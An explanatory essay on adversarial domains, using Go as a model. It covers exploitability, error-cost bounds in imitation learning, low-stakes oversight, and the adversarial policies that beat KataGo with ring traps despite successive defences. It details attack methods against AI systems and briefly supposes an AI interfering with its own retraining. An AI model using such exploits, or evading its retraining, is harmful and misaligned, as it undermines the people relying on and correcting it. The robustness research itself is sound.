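# Real-world domains that punish errors like an adversarial game: trading, cybersecurity and military conflict

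## What makes a domain resemble a game such as Go

Computers have played Go, a two-player board game, better than people since March 2016, when the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Go has also become a model for situations in which an adversary looks for mistakes and a single mistake can decide the outcome. Trading, computer security and war seem to fit that description. Go programs have a weakness that is hard to see because they play so well, so how closely these domains resemble Go matters to anyone who wants to use artificial intelligence (AI) in them.

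Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 intersections of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed, but a player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. At the end, each side counts the territory it has surrounded, and the higher score wins, regardless of the margin. A group becomes permanently safe when it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, because an attacker would have to fill both at once and may place only one stone per turn. Much of the skill lies in judging which groups can still make two eyes. A player who misjudges a small group loses a few points and may win them back elsewhere, but one who misjudges a large group often has to resign.

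### Zero-sum games, best responses and exploitability

Go is a *zero-sum game*, meaning that whatever one side gains, the other loses. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the two results always add up to zero. Most dealings between people are not zero-sum. When a baker sells a loaf, both the baker and the customer benefit, and neither has any reason to hope that the other makes a mistake.

In a finite zero-sum game for two players, each side has some way of playing that guarantees it a certain average result whatever the other side does. That result is the value of the game, and perfect play means securing it every time. To measure how far an imperfect player falls short, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from the *best response*: the way of playing that gains most against this one player, chosen by an opponent who knows all of the player's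 habits. *Exploitability* is the value of perfect play minus the player's result against that opponent:

exploitability of π = V − v(π, b(π))

Here π is the player's fixed way of choosing moves, V is the value of the game, b(π) is the best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is the player's average score against that response. In a game where the two seats differ, as Black and White do in Go, the usual measure averages over both. A perfect player has an exploitability of zero.

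Rock-paper-scissors illustrates the formula. A win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. Both sides have equal chances, so the value of the game is 0. If a player chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins 1/2 of the rounds and loses 1/4, for an average gain of 1/2 − 1/4 = 1/4 per round. Always playing rock would gain 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, and always playing scissors would gain 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. Mixing the three replies can't do better than the best of them, so the best response is to play paper every time. The player's average result against it is −1/4, so the exploitability is 0 − (−1/4) = 1/4.

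The player who favours rock breaks even against someone who picks the three options evenly, so the results of a thousand rounds against such an opponent would not reveal the weakness. Picking evenly is perfect play in this game, but Timbers and colleagues point out that it only ties, on average, with an opponent who plays rock every time. A player can therefore be safe against everybody and still fail to profit from an obvious flaw. A strategy that does profit from the flaw may be very bad in general. Always choosing paper wins an average of a quarter of a point per round from the player who favours rock, but loses every round to anyone who switches to scissors.

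Nobody can compute exploitability exactly for Go, because the calculation must cover every decision point and Go has roughly 10^170 of them. Timbers and colleagues estimated it by training a second program to beat the first and measuring how much it won. In Liar's Dice and a miniature form of poker, two small games where the exact value is known, the trained opponents won between 86% and nearly 100% of that value. The estimate is a lower bound, since a stronger opponent might win more.

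Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a winning line of play is to find. A strong chess player who loses to one ingenious line and a player who always resigns are equally exploitable, because each loses every game to its best response. Timbers and colleagues therefore propose recording how much training the opponent needed as well.

### The question that Go raises about AI

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents of this kind against KataGo, a leading Go program that plays far above human level. The opponents won more than 97% of their games without playing Go well. David Wu, who first developed KataGo, told Scientific American (*Can AI Be Superhuman?*) that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". *Average-case performance* is how well a system does on ordinary inputs, and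 *worst-case performance* is how well it does on the inputs it handles worst.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) treats the flaws found in Go programs as a warning for other AI systems, especially those that run critical infrastructure or trade automatically, where bad actors have a reason to look for flaws. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) argues that Go should be an easy place to build a program without such flaws. Go programs are already much stronger than people, an attacker has a limited set of legal moves, and because the game is adversarial, making a program harder to exploit need not weaken its ordinary play. The defences tested in the paper still failed, and it concludes that if robustness is out of reach in Go, it will probably be even harder to achieve in open-ended work.

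Most work, unlike Go, has no opponent. An agent that tidies a spreadsheet or plans a holiday doesn't face anyone who has trained for months to make it fail, and when it makes a mistake, somebody usually notices and corrects it. A flaw that only a dedicated adversary can find may never harm the agent's owner.

These positions conflict less than they seem to. The Go experiments are strong evidence that a very capable system can still have weaknesses. How much harm a weakness does depends on whether anybody is looking for it and how serious a single failure is. Go is the worst case on both counts, because the opponent is looking for weaknesses and a single failure can lose the game.

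### An opponent who searches, and a high cost per error

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* uses an example to distinguish passive dangers from active ones. A traveller must cross a river by one of three bridges. The first is safe, falling rocks kill one in ten people who use the second, and cobras kill one in five on the third. She can study the rocks and snakes for as long as she likes before taking the safe bridge, because neither will change its pattern to catch her.

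Now suppose that she is a fugitive, and that a pursuer with a gun waits at the far end of one bridge. The pursuer would expect her at the safe bridge, so perhaps she should risk the rocks, but the pursuer can follow that reasoning too, and so on without end. With these figures, and counting any death as a success for the pursuer, her best plan is to choose at random, taking the safe bridge about 30% of the time, the rocks 33% and the cobras 37%. She then survives about 60% of the time wherever the pursuer stands. If she always takes the safe bridge, as she did before, a pursuer who knows this kills her for certain. That habit was flawless against rocks and snakes, but its exploitability is now 0.6, the entire value of the game to her.

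The pursuer is an *optimizing opponent*, another agent that searches for the actions that gain most from one's weaknesses. The rocks are just as deadly without being an opponent, so the river can be an *unforgiving domain* with or without a pursuer. In an unforgiving domain, a single error can lose most of what is at stake and cannot be corrected in time. A domain can have an optimizing opponent, be unforgiving, both or neither, which gives four combinations.

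| | One error costs a great deal | One error costs little |
|---|---|---|
| **An opponent searches for errors** | Go | Spam filtering |
| **Nobody searches for errors** | Driving | Drafting an email |

A driver who looks away for two seconds at the wrong moment may die, but the other drivers are trying to avoid the crash too. Spammers constantly reword their messages to get past filters, but a message that gets through takes the recipient only a second or two to delete. Somebody emailing a colleague faces neither an opponent nor serious harm from a mistake. The writer can reread the email before sending it, and the colleague will generally work out what a clumsy sentence means.

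Which category an activity belongs in depends far more on who stands to gain from an error and what the error can set off than on what the task is called. A junk message that tricks an employee into giving up a password is much closer to Go than one that advertises watches. An email is also closer to Go when it is sent to the other side in a lawsuit, who will search it for admissions.

In Go, errors are damaging and an opponent looks for them. Zero-sum scoring connects these two properties because any damage to one side is a gain for the other, so the more damaging an error is, the more an opponent gains by finding it. A car crash, by contrast, harms the driver without benefiting anyone. An opponent also changes how often an error matters. A system that fails in one situation out of 10,000 will fail in about one task out of 10,000 if nobody interferes, but an opponent who has found that situation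 may be able to produce it every time. Gleave and colleagues note that the positions that defeated KataGo rarely come up in games between people.

### Where else Go and the world part company

Go has other features that most work lacks. Its rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, neither can decline to play on, and after every loss the next game starts from an empty board. Some of these features make Go harder than real-world work and others make it easier, so anyone drawing conclusions from Go about "more open-ended" work has to consider each feature separately.

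Fixed rules make Go easier than an *open-world domain*, which has no fixed list of situations, moves or rules. A system working in such a domain will sooner or later meet something that nobody prepared it for. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that machine learning research mostly avoids this problem by assuming that the situations a system meets in use resemble those it met in training. Their examples include driving programs that faltered at traffic lights being carried on a trailer, or at a moving plastic bag. No enemy arranged these events, and engineers could not have given each one a probability beforehand, because they would have had to think of it first. Spare capacity helps a system cope with such events. For example, an airliner that carries more fuel than it needs to reach its destination costs slightly more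 to fly on a normal day, but is much better off when something unexpected happens.

An open world also gives an opponent more options. In Go the attacker must place a stone on a legal point or pass, while a fraudster can forge a document, bribe a clerk or do something nobody anticipated. But people can also change the rules of a market or an office after an attack, which Go players can't do in the middle of a game.

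The effect of full information is less clear. Both Go players see the whole board, whereas a trader cannot see what rivals hold and a network's defenders cannot watch an intruder prepare. Hidden information makes the task harder for the system, but also for its attacker. The opponents that Tseng and colleagues trained could not inspect the Go program's inner workings, but they could test its response to any position, and the program did not change while they practised. Someone attacking a company's private system may get only a few tries before the company notices, and may find that the system has changed by the next attempt.

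The world is most clearly easier than Go in that an agent can often decline to act. A Go player may pass, but the opponent then moves again, and resigning means losing. An AI agent can often stop, ask a person, or leave a job undone. Lehman and colleagues imagine an agent that finds an unknown mushroom whose features fall among those of mushrooms it has learned to eat. Extrapolating from past meals would favour eating it, but leaving it alone is more sensible, since the agent would miss only one meal and a mistake could be fatal. Declining is not always possible, however. A car at speed, for example, has no neutral action. An agent also has to detect that something is wrong before it can decline. KataGo failed to do this and kept rating its surrounded group as safe until nothing could save it, so an option to call for help would have made no difference in those games.

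Learning is easier in Go because each loss is followed by a fresh start. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and losing one of those games did no lasting damage, so it could lose as often as learning required. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, commonly divides experience into separate episodes in this way. In the real world, as Lehman and colleagues observe, one episode affects the next. A robot that strains its motors to finish each task slightly faster looks better in every trial but wears out sooner. Some training methods assume, for mathematical convenience, that no failure is irrecoverable, but a trading firm that loses all its capital has nothing left to trade with, however much it has learned.

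## How much a single error costs

Heavy penalties for errors can make a task harder to learn. In *Learning From Feedback*, Hogarth, Gibbs and colleagues (1991) use *exactingness* to mean how severely a task punishes departures from the best decision, and they call a task lenient if it punishes them lightly. They ran five experiments with the same computer game on volunteers recruited around the University of Chicago.

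### Exactingness and learning

On each turn a player saw a number, W, and chose another number, Q, between 1 and 1,000. The best choice, D, depended almost entirely on W, but players had to work out how, mainly from the score they received:

points = 500 − a(Q − D)²

The constant a sets how exacting the game is. It was 0.01 in the lenient version, 0.05 in the intermediate one and 0.50 in the exacting one. A choice that missed D by 50 scored 475 points in the lenient version, 375 in the intermediate one and −750 in the exacting one. To compare the versions fairly, the researchers measured how far choices fell from D instead of using points.

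In the first experiment, 121 people played two rounds of 30 turns. In the second round, players of the intermediate game missed by 106 on average, against 150 in the lenient game and 161 in the exacting one, so performance plotted against exactingness forms an inverted U. Hogarth and colleagues suggest that a lenient game gives good and bad choices nearly the same score, so players learn little from it, while an exacting game makes almost everything look like failure. Only 5% of the exacting group had an average score above zero in the second round. People who keep seeing bad scores keep changing their approach, and abandon some that only needed refining. The exacting group's choices were the most erratic of the three.

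Half the players also earned a cent for every point their average was above zero. In the lenient game, the money cut the average miss over both rounds from 211 to 141. It made no real difference in the intermediate game. In the exacting game, paid players did slightly worse than unpaid players (199 against 181), but that gap could easily be due to chance.

The second and third experiments show how far the result about incentives extends. The second replaced money with a target by giving players a false figure for how well other students had done. High targets helped in the lenient game and hurt in the exacting one, but the effect was clear only in the first round. In the third, every paid player earned something and better play earned more, but the incentives had no measurable effect on performance. The original result seems to depend on a sharp line between success and failure.

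In the fourth experiment, newcomers who had spent two rounds trying to understand the game, without worrying about their score, did about as well in a paid third round as people who had been paid from the start, but took roughly 50% longer over it. By then, it made almost no difference whether people had learned on the lenient or the exacting version.

In the fifth experiment, the computer revealed D after every turn. This time the exacting group did better, missing by about 17 in the second round, compared with 40 for the lenient group. The researchers had dropped 11 of their 90 players as outliers, ten of them from the exacting game, so the advantage may not extend to everyone. Still, the reversal suggests that harsh penalties harm learning most when people are told they were wrong but not what would have been right.

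### Errors that carry over into later steps

A terrible turn in that game had no effect on the next one. In many tasks it would, and the cost of an error then includes everything it spoils afterwards. Researchers in imitation learning, where a system learns to act by copying an expert's decisions, have a measure for this. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, define the *recoverability* parameter, μ, as

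μ = the largest value of R(s, a*) − R(s, a)

Here s is any situation, a* is the expert's action in it and a is any other action. R(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in s and then acting as the expert would. So μ is the most expected reward that one wrong action can lose if every later action is correct, and it is small in a forgiving domain.

Suppose a task has T steps (T is called the horizon), each worth one point, and a system errs on a fraction ε of them. It will make about Tε errors. If each error loses at most μ points, the total loss is at most about μTε, so doubling the length of the task doubles this limit if μ stays the same. If an error can ruin everything that follows, μ is about as large as T itself and the limit becomes T²ε. Doubling the length then quadruples the limit, because the system makes about twice as many errors and each can lose twice as many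 points. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates both the T²ε bound, which dates from 2010, and the μTε bound, which dates from 2011.

Suppose a task has 200 steps and the system has an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of error on each step. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. If an error loses only the step where it happens, the expected loss is 200 × 0.001 = 0.2 steps. If the first error ends the task, the expected loss is about 18.8 steps, over 90 times as much. The loss is larger because an error that ends the task comes, on average, around the middle, so about 100 steps are lost.

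| Length of task | Chance of at least one error | Loss if an error costs 1 step | Loss if an error costs 10 steps | Loss if the first error ends the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 steps | 18% | 0.2 | about 2 | 18.8 |
| 400 steps | 33% | 0.4 | about 4 | 70.5 |
| 1,000 steps | 63% | 1 | about 10 | 368 |

The system is equally accurate in every cell of the table. To cut the loss from 18.8 steps to 0.2 through accuracy alone, its error rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. Making errors repairable would achieve the same reduction with no gain in accuracy, which is why devices that make errors reversible can be so useful.

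### LOOP and CLIFF

To recover from an error, a system needs the error to be repairable and also needs to know how to repair it. *Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses two small problems to separate the two conditions. In LOOP, the aim is to spend as much time as possible in one state. A wrong move leads to a state that the expert never visits, but an expert who landed there would lose only one step getting back, so the recoverability parameter is 1. In CLIFF, a wrong move drops the learner into a state that nobody can leave, so the parameter is as large as the horizon.

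A learner that has only watched the expert can do badly in both. In LOOP, the expert never makes the mistake that leads to the unfamiliar state, so the demonstrations don't show what to do there, and the learner may keep making errors until time runs out. Spencer and colleagues describe a similar problem with a self-driving car. Human drivers who are braking usually continue to brake, so a car trained on their driving learns that its last action strongly predicts its next one, and once it brakes by mistake, it keeps braking.

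In LOOP, the loss falls back to the μTε pattern if the expert watches the learner and says what to do in the situations the learner gets into. This teaching doesn't help at the bottom of the cliff, where even the expert is stuck, so the learner has to avoid falling. Swamy and colleagues show that in such problems, the learner's error rate at a critical point must shrink in inverse proportion to the task's length for the loss to grow only linearly.

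CLIFF also shows why an average error rate can mislead. Suppose a learner makes the fatal move 20% of the time on the first of 200 steps and would never err on any other. Its average error rate along the expert's path is 0.2/200, or one in 1,000, the same as in the table. Its expected loss is 0.2 × 200 = 40 steps, which is the full T²ε and more than twice the 18.8 expected when errors are spread evenly. The average leaves out where the errors occur, which matters even more when an opponent chooses the situation.

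### When longer tasks are less costly than the bound suggests

Foster and colleagues showed that behaviour cloning, the plain copying of recorded demonstrations, often scales better with the length of a task than researchers had for years inferred from the T²ε bound. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, the standard training objective for language models, which penalises a system more the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. With a given number of demonstrations, the system's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to the length of the task, even if errors are irreversible.

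They analyze whole runs instead of individual steps. The learner loses reward only in runs where it departs from the expert, and it can lose at most the total reward at stake, so its expected loss is at most the probability of any departure multiplied by that total. Training with the logarithmic loss reduces this probability, and under the right conditions the upper bound on it does not grow with the length of the task. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of the reward that the learner lost stayed flat or fell slightly as the task got longer.

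The conditions are fairly demanding. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation, and the learner must be able to represent the expert's behaviour exactly and use the same parameters at every step, so that what it learns on one step carries over to the others. If the expert acts partly at random, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the horizon. Spencer and colleagues conclude something similar about the second condition. When the learner can represent the expert, more data drives its errors towards zero and simple cloning works well, as it did on the field's usual benchmarks. When it can't, and the demonstrations leave some situations out, growth with the square of the horizon is unavoidable unless the expert keeps stepping in. They suspect that many real problems fall in between, because the demonstrations cover every situation at least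 occasionally, so the learner has something to copy when it goes wrong.

Foster and colleagues' result changes what one should expect of training, but the arithmetic in the table still holds. A system that errs at random on one step in 1,000 still loses, on average, 18.8 steps out of 200 if its first error is fatal.

### When average performance is enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation *low-stakes* if any small number of decisions matters very little. Nobody then needs to worry about individual errors, and people care only about average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

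Christiano's formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the most that one decision can change the outcome if all later decisions are good, which is essentially the recoverability parameter. The second, k, is the number of further decisions the system makes before it can learn from a given one. The aim is to keep the total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that behaves as intended, within a fixed multiple of ρk√T. The allowed loss per decision therefore shrinks as the system makes more decisions. If ρ is 1, k is 10 and the multiple is 1, the system may lose 1,000 points over 10,000 decisions, or 0.1 each, and 10,000 points over a million decisions, or 0.01 each.

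Average performance is then enough because the system can train on whatever situations turn up. When the world changes, the system performs badly until people retrain it on the new cases, but this does little harm because no single decision matters much. Nobody has to foresee the rare, awkward cases. A large ρ breaks the argument, because the first awkward case may do more harm than all later learning can make up for. A large k also breaks it, because a system that makes a million decisions before anyone retrains it can repeat a minor error a million times. The condition also fails if the system can interfere with its own retraining.

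However, the mathematical guarantee behind the √T covers only a simple class of learning problems, and Christiano's case for extending it to neural networks is informal. Low stakes per decision also don't rule out great harm in total. If people can't understand what a system is doing, things may get steadily worse through thousands of small steps, none of them alarming on its own.

### How reliable the best models are on easy questions

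Current AI models still make elementary mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a family counted only if a model answered all four variants correctly on all four tries, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual tasks than on text.

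These figures come from an exam that deliberately gathers weak spots, so they are not error rates for everyday work. The researchers built each family around a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong at least once in four attempts. Human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

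Faisal also gives the scores of the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered 97.8% of questions correctly on one try and got all 16 answers right in 92.4% of families. If its errors had been independent, like those in the 200-step example, it would have got all 16 right in only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families. This clustering helps anyone who needs 16 correct answers in a row, because more runs are free of errors. But it also makes asking the same question again a weaker check than it looks, because a question that has produced one wrong answer is more likely than most to produce another.

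## What an opponent who searches for errors adds

An error rate predicts failures only as long as situations turn up by chance. An opponent picks the ones that a system handles badly, so the two cases call for different sums:

average loss = the sum, over all situations, of (how often it arises × the loss in it)

loss against an opponent = the largest loss in any situation the opponent can bring about

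A failure too rare to affect an average test score can still decide every contest against an opponent who searches for errors, because the opponent can trigger it deliberately, however rarely it would otherwise occur.

### From one in 10,000 to every time

Suppose one in every 10,000 inputs always makes a system fail. Someone who uses the system 1,000 times for ordinary purposes has a chance of 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%, of encountering the flaw. An attacker who makes 50,000 independent tries has a chance of 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.3%, of finding it. Over the next 1,000 uses, the ordinary user can expect 0.1 failures, while an attacker who has found the flaw can cause 1,000 by submitting the same input every time.

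Making the flaw ten times rarer helps the ordinary user more than it hurts the attacker. At one input in 100,000, the user's chance of encountering it in 1,000 uses drops to about 1%. The attacker's chance drops to 39% with 50,000 tries but is back to 99.3% with 500,000, and an attacker who succeeds can repeat the failure as often as before. Real attackers also do better than blind guessing, because they can use near misses to decide where to look next.

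A system with a better average score can do worse against an attacker. One system might err at random on 1% of inputs, so that an input that fails once will probably work the next time. Another might err on only one input in 10,000, but always on the same one. Ordinary users should prefer the second system because it fails them a hundred times less often. But an attacker who has found its flaw can make it fail every time, while the first system still fails only 1% of the time.

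The assumptions behind this arithmetic are that each try takes few resources, that the attacker can recognise a success and that the flaw stays in place. All three held in Go.

### How researchers attacked KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained an *adversarial policy*, a way of playing meant to beat one particular system rather than to play well in general, against KataGo. Like any player, it could only place stones or pass. It could also query KataGo's neural network, but not inspect the network's internal workings.

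The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo, whereas KataGo had trained by playing itself. The attacker started from a random network and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. Both programs choose moves by searching possible continuations, and the number of *visits* measures how much they search per move. In its search, the attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

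An attacker that loses every game learns very little, so the researchers started theirs against early, weak versions of KataGo. Once the attacker was winning more than half its games, they moved it on to a stronger version. They later raised this threshold to three quarters and gradually increased KataGo's search to 131,072 visits per move.

The first successful attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. Training this attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against a KataGo that played without search. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the outcome could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. When they repeated the training against the patched program, they got a different, much stronger attacker.

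That second attacker used 14% as much training compute as KataGo and played about a million games, compared with KataGo's 57 million. A version from partway through training, at 7.6% of KataGo's compute, won 94% of its games against the patched program at 4,096 visits. The finished attacker, using only 600 visits per move, also beat the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games played | Attacker's wins |
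|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Searching more helped in ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move at 1,600 visits. At 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions taken from games that KataGo had lost at a million visits, it still chose a losing move every time at a billion visits.

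### The ring, and why amateurs can beat the attacker

The attack gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones that looks doomed. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyzed, the attacker began the inner group on move 20 and the encirclement on move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move at any time until move 189. In such games, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

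David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the same empty points more than once. It seems to add up the empty points around a group by passing information from stone to stone. When the stones form a ring, the information can travel all the way round and the network can count the same points again, so the group looks very safe. Experiments fit this hypothesis. When researchers changed a stone or two to break a ring, without changing the best move or the safety of any group, many versions of KataGo evaluated the position completely differently.

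The attacker plays badly. A Go novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public Go server, where it played over 2,300 games in a month, it ranked at about novice level. It gives away most of the board to set up its trap, which works only if the other side ignores the danger. A person notices that the ring could be captured, saves it and keeps the lead.

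The results therefore form a cycle in which the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker. No single scale of playing strength can represent this. A rating based on games against ordinary opponents would predict that the attacker loses to KataGo every time.

The attacker also sometimes beat two other superhuman programs without further training, winning 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 games against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs, and the attacker was still predicting its opponents' moves as if they were KataGo.

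People did far better with the method. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and used it without a computer's help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the server, and also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used ring attacks to beat several more top programs.

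Enthusiasts and professionals had been playing against KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited this weakness. Large rings rarely come up by chance, so years of ordinary games had provided almost no evidence of how KataGo would fare against an opponent who built them on purpose.

### Three defences and how each one fell

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions that Wu had chosen by hand. The original attacker won none of 400 games against a network released the following May, at 1,600 visits. The researchers then trained the attacker further, using about half as much compute again as the original attack, and it won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits. It had also become more specialised, and its win rate against the old KataGo dropped from 97% to 56%.

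At the AI conference AAAI 2025, Tseng and colleagues reported tests of three defences. One was this same training on ring positions, which KataGo's developers had continued and extended. A new attacker beat the December 2023 network with a different kind of trap, in which KataGo needlessly gave up two stones and then could not make the capture it needed in return, because a rule of Go forbids moves that repeat an earlier board position. Another attacker beat the same network with a ring. The developers added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training in February 2024, but yet another attacker, which builds a larger, oblong ring, beat the network released in May.

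The researchers also ran nine rounds of an arms race. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest attacker until its win rate levelled off, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to the attackers it had trained against, but the ninth-round attacker, which it had not trained against, still won often. A separate attacker, trained without access to the intermediate versions, also succeeded, but only when KataGo searched little. According to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, this attacker lures KataGo into linking its stones with a shape that is normally hard to cut, and then threatens to cut it.

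For the last defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a program of professional strength that used a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network builds up information from small neighbouring areas of the board, while a vision transformer can relate distant parts directly. The original attacker won 2.5% of games against the new program at 512 visits without adjustment, and a retrained version won most games even at high search.

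| Defence | New attack | Defended program's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | Ring | 65,536 | 27% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
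| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ring, separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The original attacker had won 72% of its games even against ten million visits of search, and most of its successors won less often against far less search. An attack could also take more computing than the defence it beat. The transformer took 563 GPU-days to train, while the original attacker, which the researchers adapted to beat it, had already taken about 2,200.

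*Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, calls defending against one known attack "quick and easy", and in the arms race the attacks took 18 times as much compute as the defences. But the defender has to move first. After KataGo's training ends, somebody trains a new attacker against the finished network. Attackers of language-model agents have the same advantage. *AutoDojo* (2026) observes that in its own automated attacks, the attacker moves last and adapts to whatever defence is in place.

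The defender would still win if what it learned from one attack helped it against the next, but KataGo's lessons carried over poorly. Successive attackers built rings of different sizes, in different places, around different inner groups. A person would see these as small variations on one trick and find them no harder to deal with, but KataGo lost to new variations even after training on many old ones.

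Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the gaps, if finding attacks took far fewer resources. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a less demanding search method, MADRID, which looks for situations where a game-playing system fails and doesn't require training an opponent first. The AAAI results appear to be the latest published work on attack and defence in Go.

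### Is the ring a curiosity?

Wu has argued that the failure is very specific. In a comment under the post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, Wu points out that KataGo correctly judges many similar life-and-death problems that don't involve a large ring, and that breaking the ring often removes the error. Wu has also suggested that convolutional networks cause the failure, because they may learn a local way of judging whether a group is alive that fails on large groups. If so, the Go results would reflect a quirk of one network design and be weak evidence about capable systems in general.

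The transformer experiment directly tested that suggestion. Gleave and colleagues had said beforehand that training a transformer from scratch on its own games would give cleaner evidence than they had. The transformer had the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues report that a hybrid of the two designs, which another group tested in 2024, was harder to fool with ring positions but still vulnerable. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would handle such positions.

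The evidence better supports Wu's narrower point. The early-passing trick and the two-stone gift show that KataGo has had weaknesses unrelated to rings, but both work less well as KataGo searches more. Every attack that still worked well when KataGo searched a lot used a ring.

But KataGo's attackers could produce a ring in game after game, so it hardly mattered that KataGo judged almost everything else correctly.

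Having ruled out convolutional networks as the cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training by self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same habits and blind spots. If neither side ever builds a ring and attacks it, neither learns that rings can be weak. Other training methods keep a varied population of opponents or aim directly at play that nobody can exploit. A method of the second kind reached a high level at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, but Tseng and colleagues list such methods as future work for Go, so their explanation remains unconfirmed.

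### Copying an expert's results without the expert's safety

KataGo taught itself, but a system that learns by copying an expert can end up with a similar gap, even if the expert has no weakness and the copy looks perfect. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning* (Tang, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves this for systems that advise a group of people, such as an app that recommends routes to drivers and has learned from an expert adviser's records.

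If every driver follows the advice, it is enough to ask how much worse any of them does than under the expert. Tang and colleagues call this the *value gap*. But drivers may ignore the advice when another route suits them better. An adviser's *regret* is the most that any one driver could gain by departing from the advice while everyone else follows it. Comparing the copy with the expert gives the *regret gap*:

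regret gap = regret under the copy − regret under the expert

Suppose the task lasts 100 steps and a driver who follows the advice earns one point per step. A driver who turns off after the first step creates a traffic pattern that is missing from the records, because the expert's drivers never turned off. The expert would have redirected the other drivers so that the stray driver still earned one point per step. Without an example to imitate, the copy may redirect them in a way that leaves the stray driver a clear road, worth two points per step for the remaining 99 steps. Regret is then 99 points under the copy and zero under the expert, although the two give identical advice in every recorded situation.

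Tang and colleagues construct a game of this kind. The copy matches the expert's behaviour exactly, so the value gap is zero, but the regret gap grows in proportion to the game's length. More records of the same kind would not help, because the crucial situation never appears in them.

To close the gap, the copy must learn what the expert would do after a deviation. One way is to have records that cover every possible situation, but plain copying then gives only a weak guarantee. The upper limit on the regret gap is inversely proportional to the share of time the expert spends in its least-visited situation, so if that share is one in 1,000, the limit is 1,000 times as high as it would be without this factor. The researchers remove the factor with a method that gives more weight to the situations that deviations lead to. The other way is to ask the expert what it would advise after each possible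 deviation. Both methods also need a form of recoverability, here a limit on how much one driver's deviation can worsen the outcome.

The theorem shows that such games exist, but it doesn't show that every copy has a large gap. The drivers also act for their own convenience and don't want to harm anyone, unlike an opponent in a zero-sum game. A program that perfectly reproduces an unbeatable player's recorded games may still be easy to beat if an opponent steers it into a position those games never reached.

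### What the Go attackers had in their favour

The Go experiments gave the attackers several advantages that an attacker elsewhere may lack:

- The target stayed frozen. KataGo learned nothing from its losses while the attacker trained.
- Tries were unlimited and cost only computing time. The attacker could play a million games against a private copy, and it lost nothing by losing most of the early ones.
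- Nobody was looking out for an attack, so a long run of bizarre games raised no alarm.
- Nobody repaired the flaw between finding it and using it.
- The target could not refuse to play, break off a strange game or call in a person.
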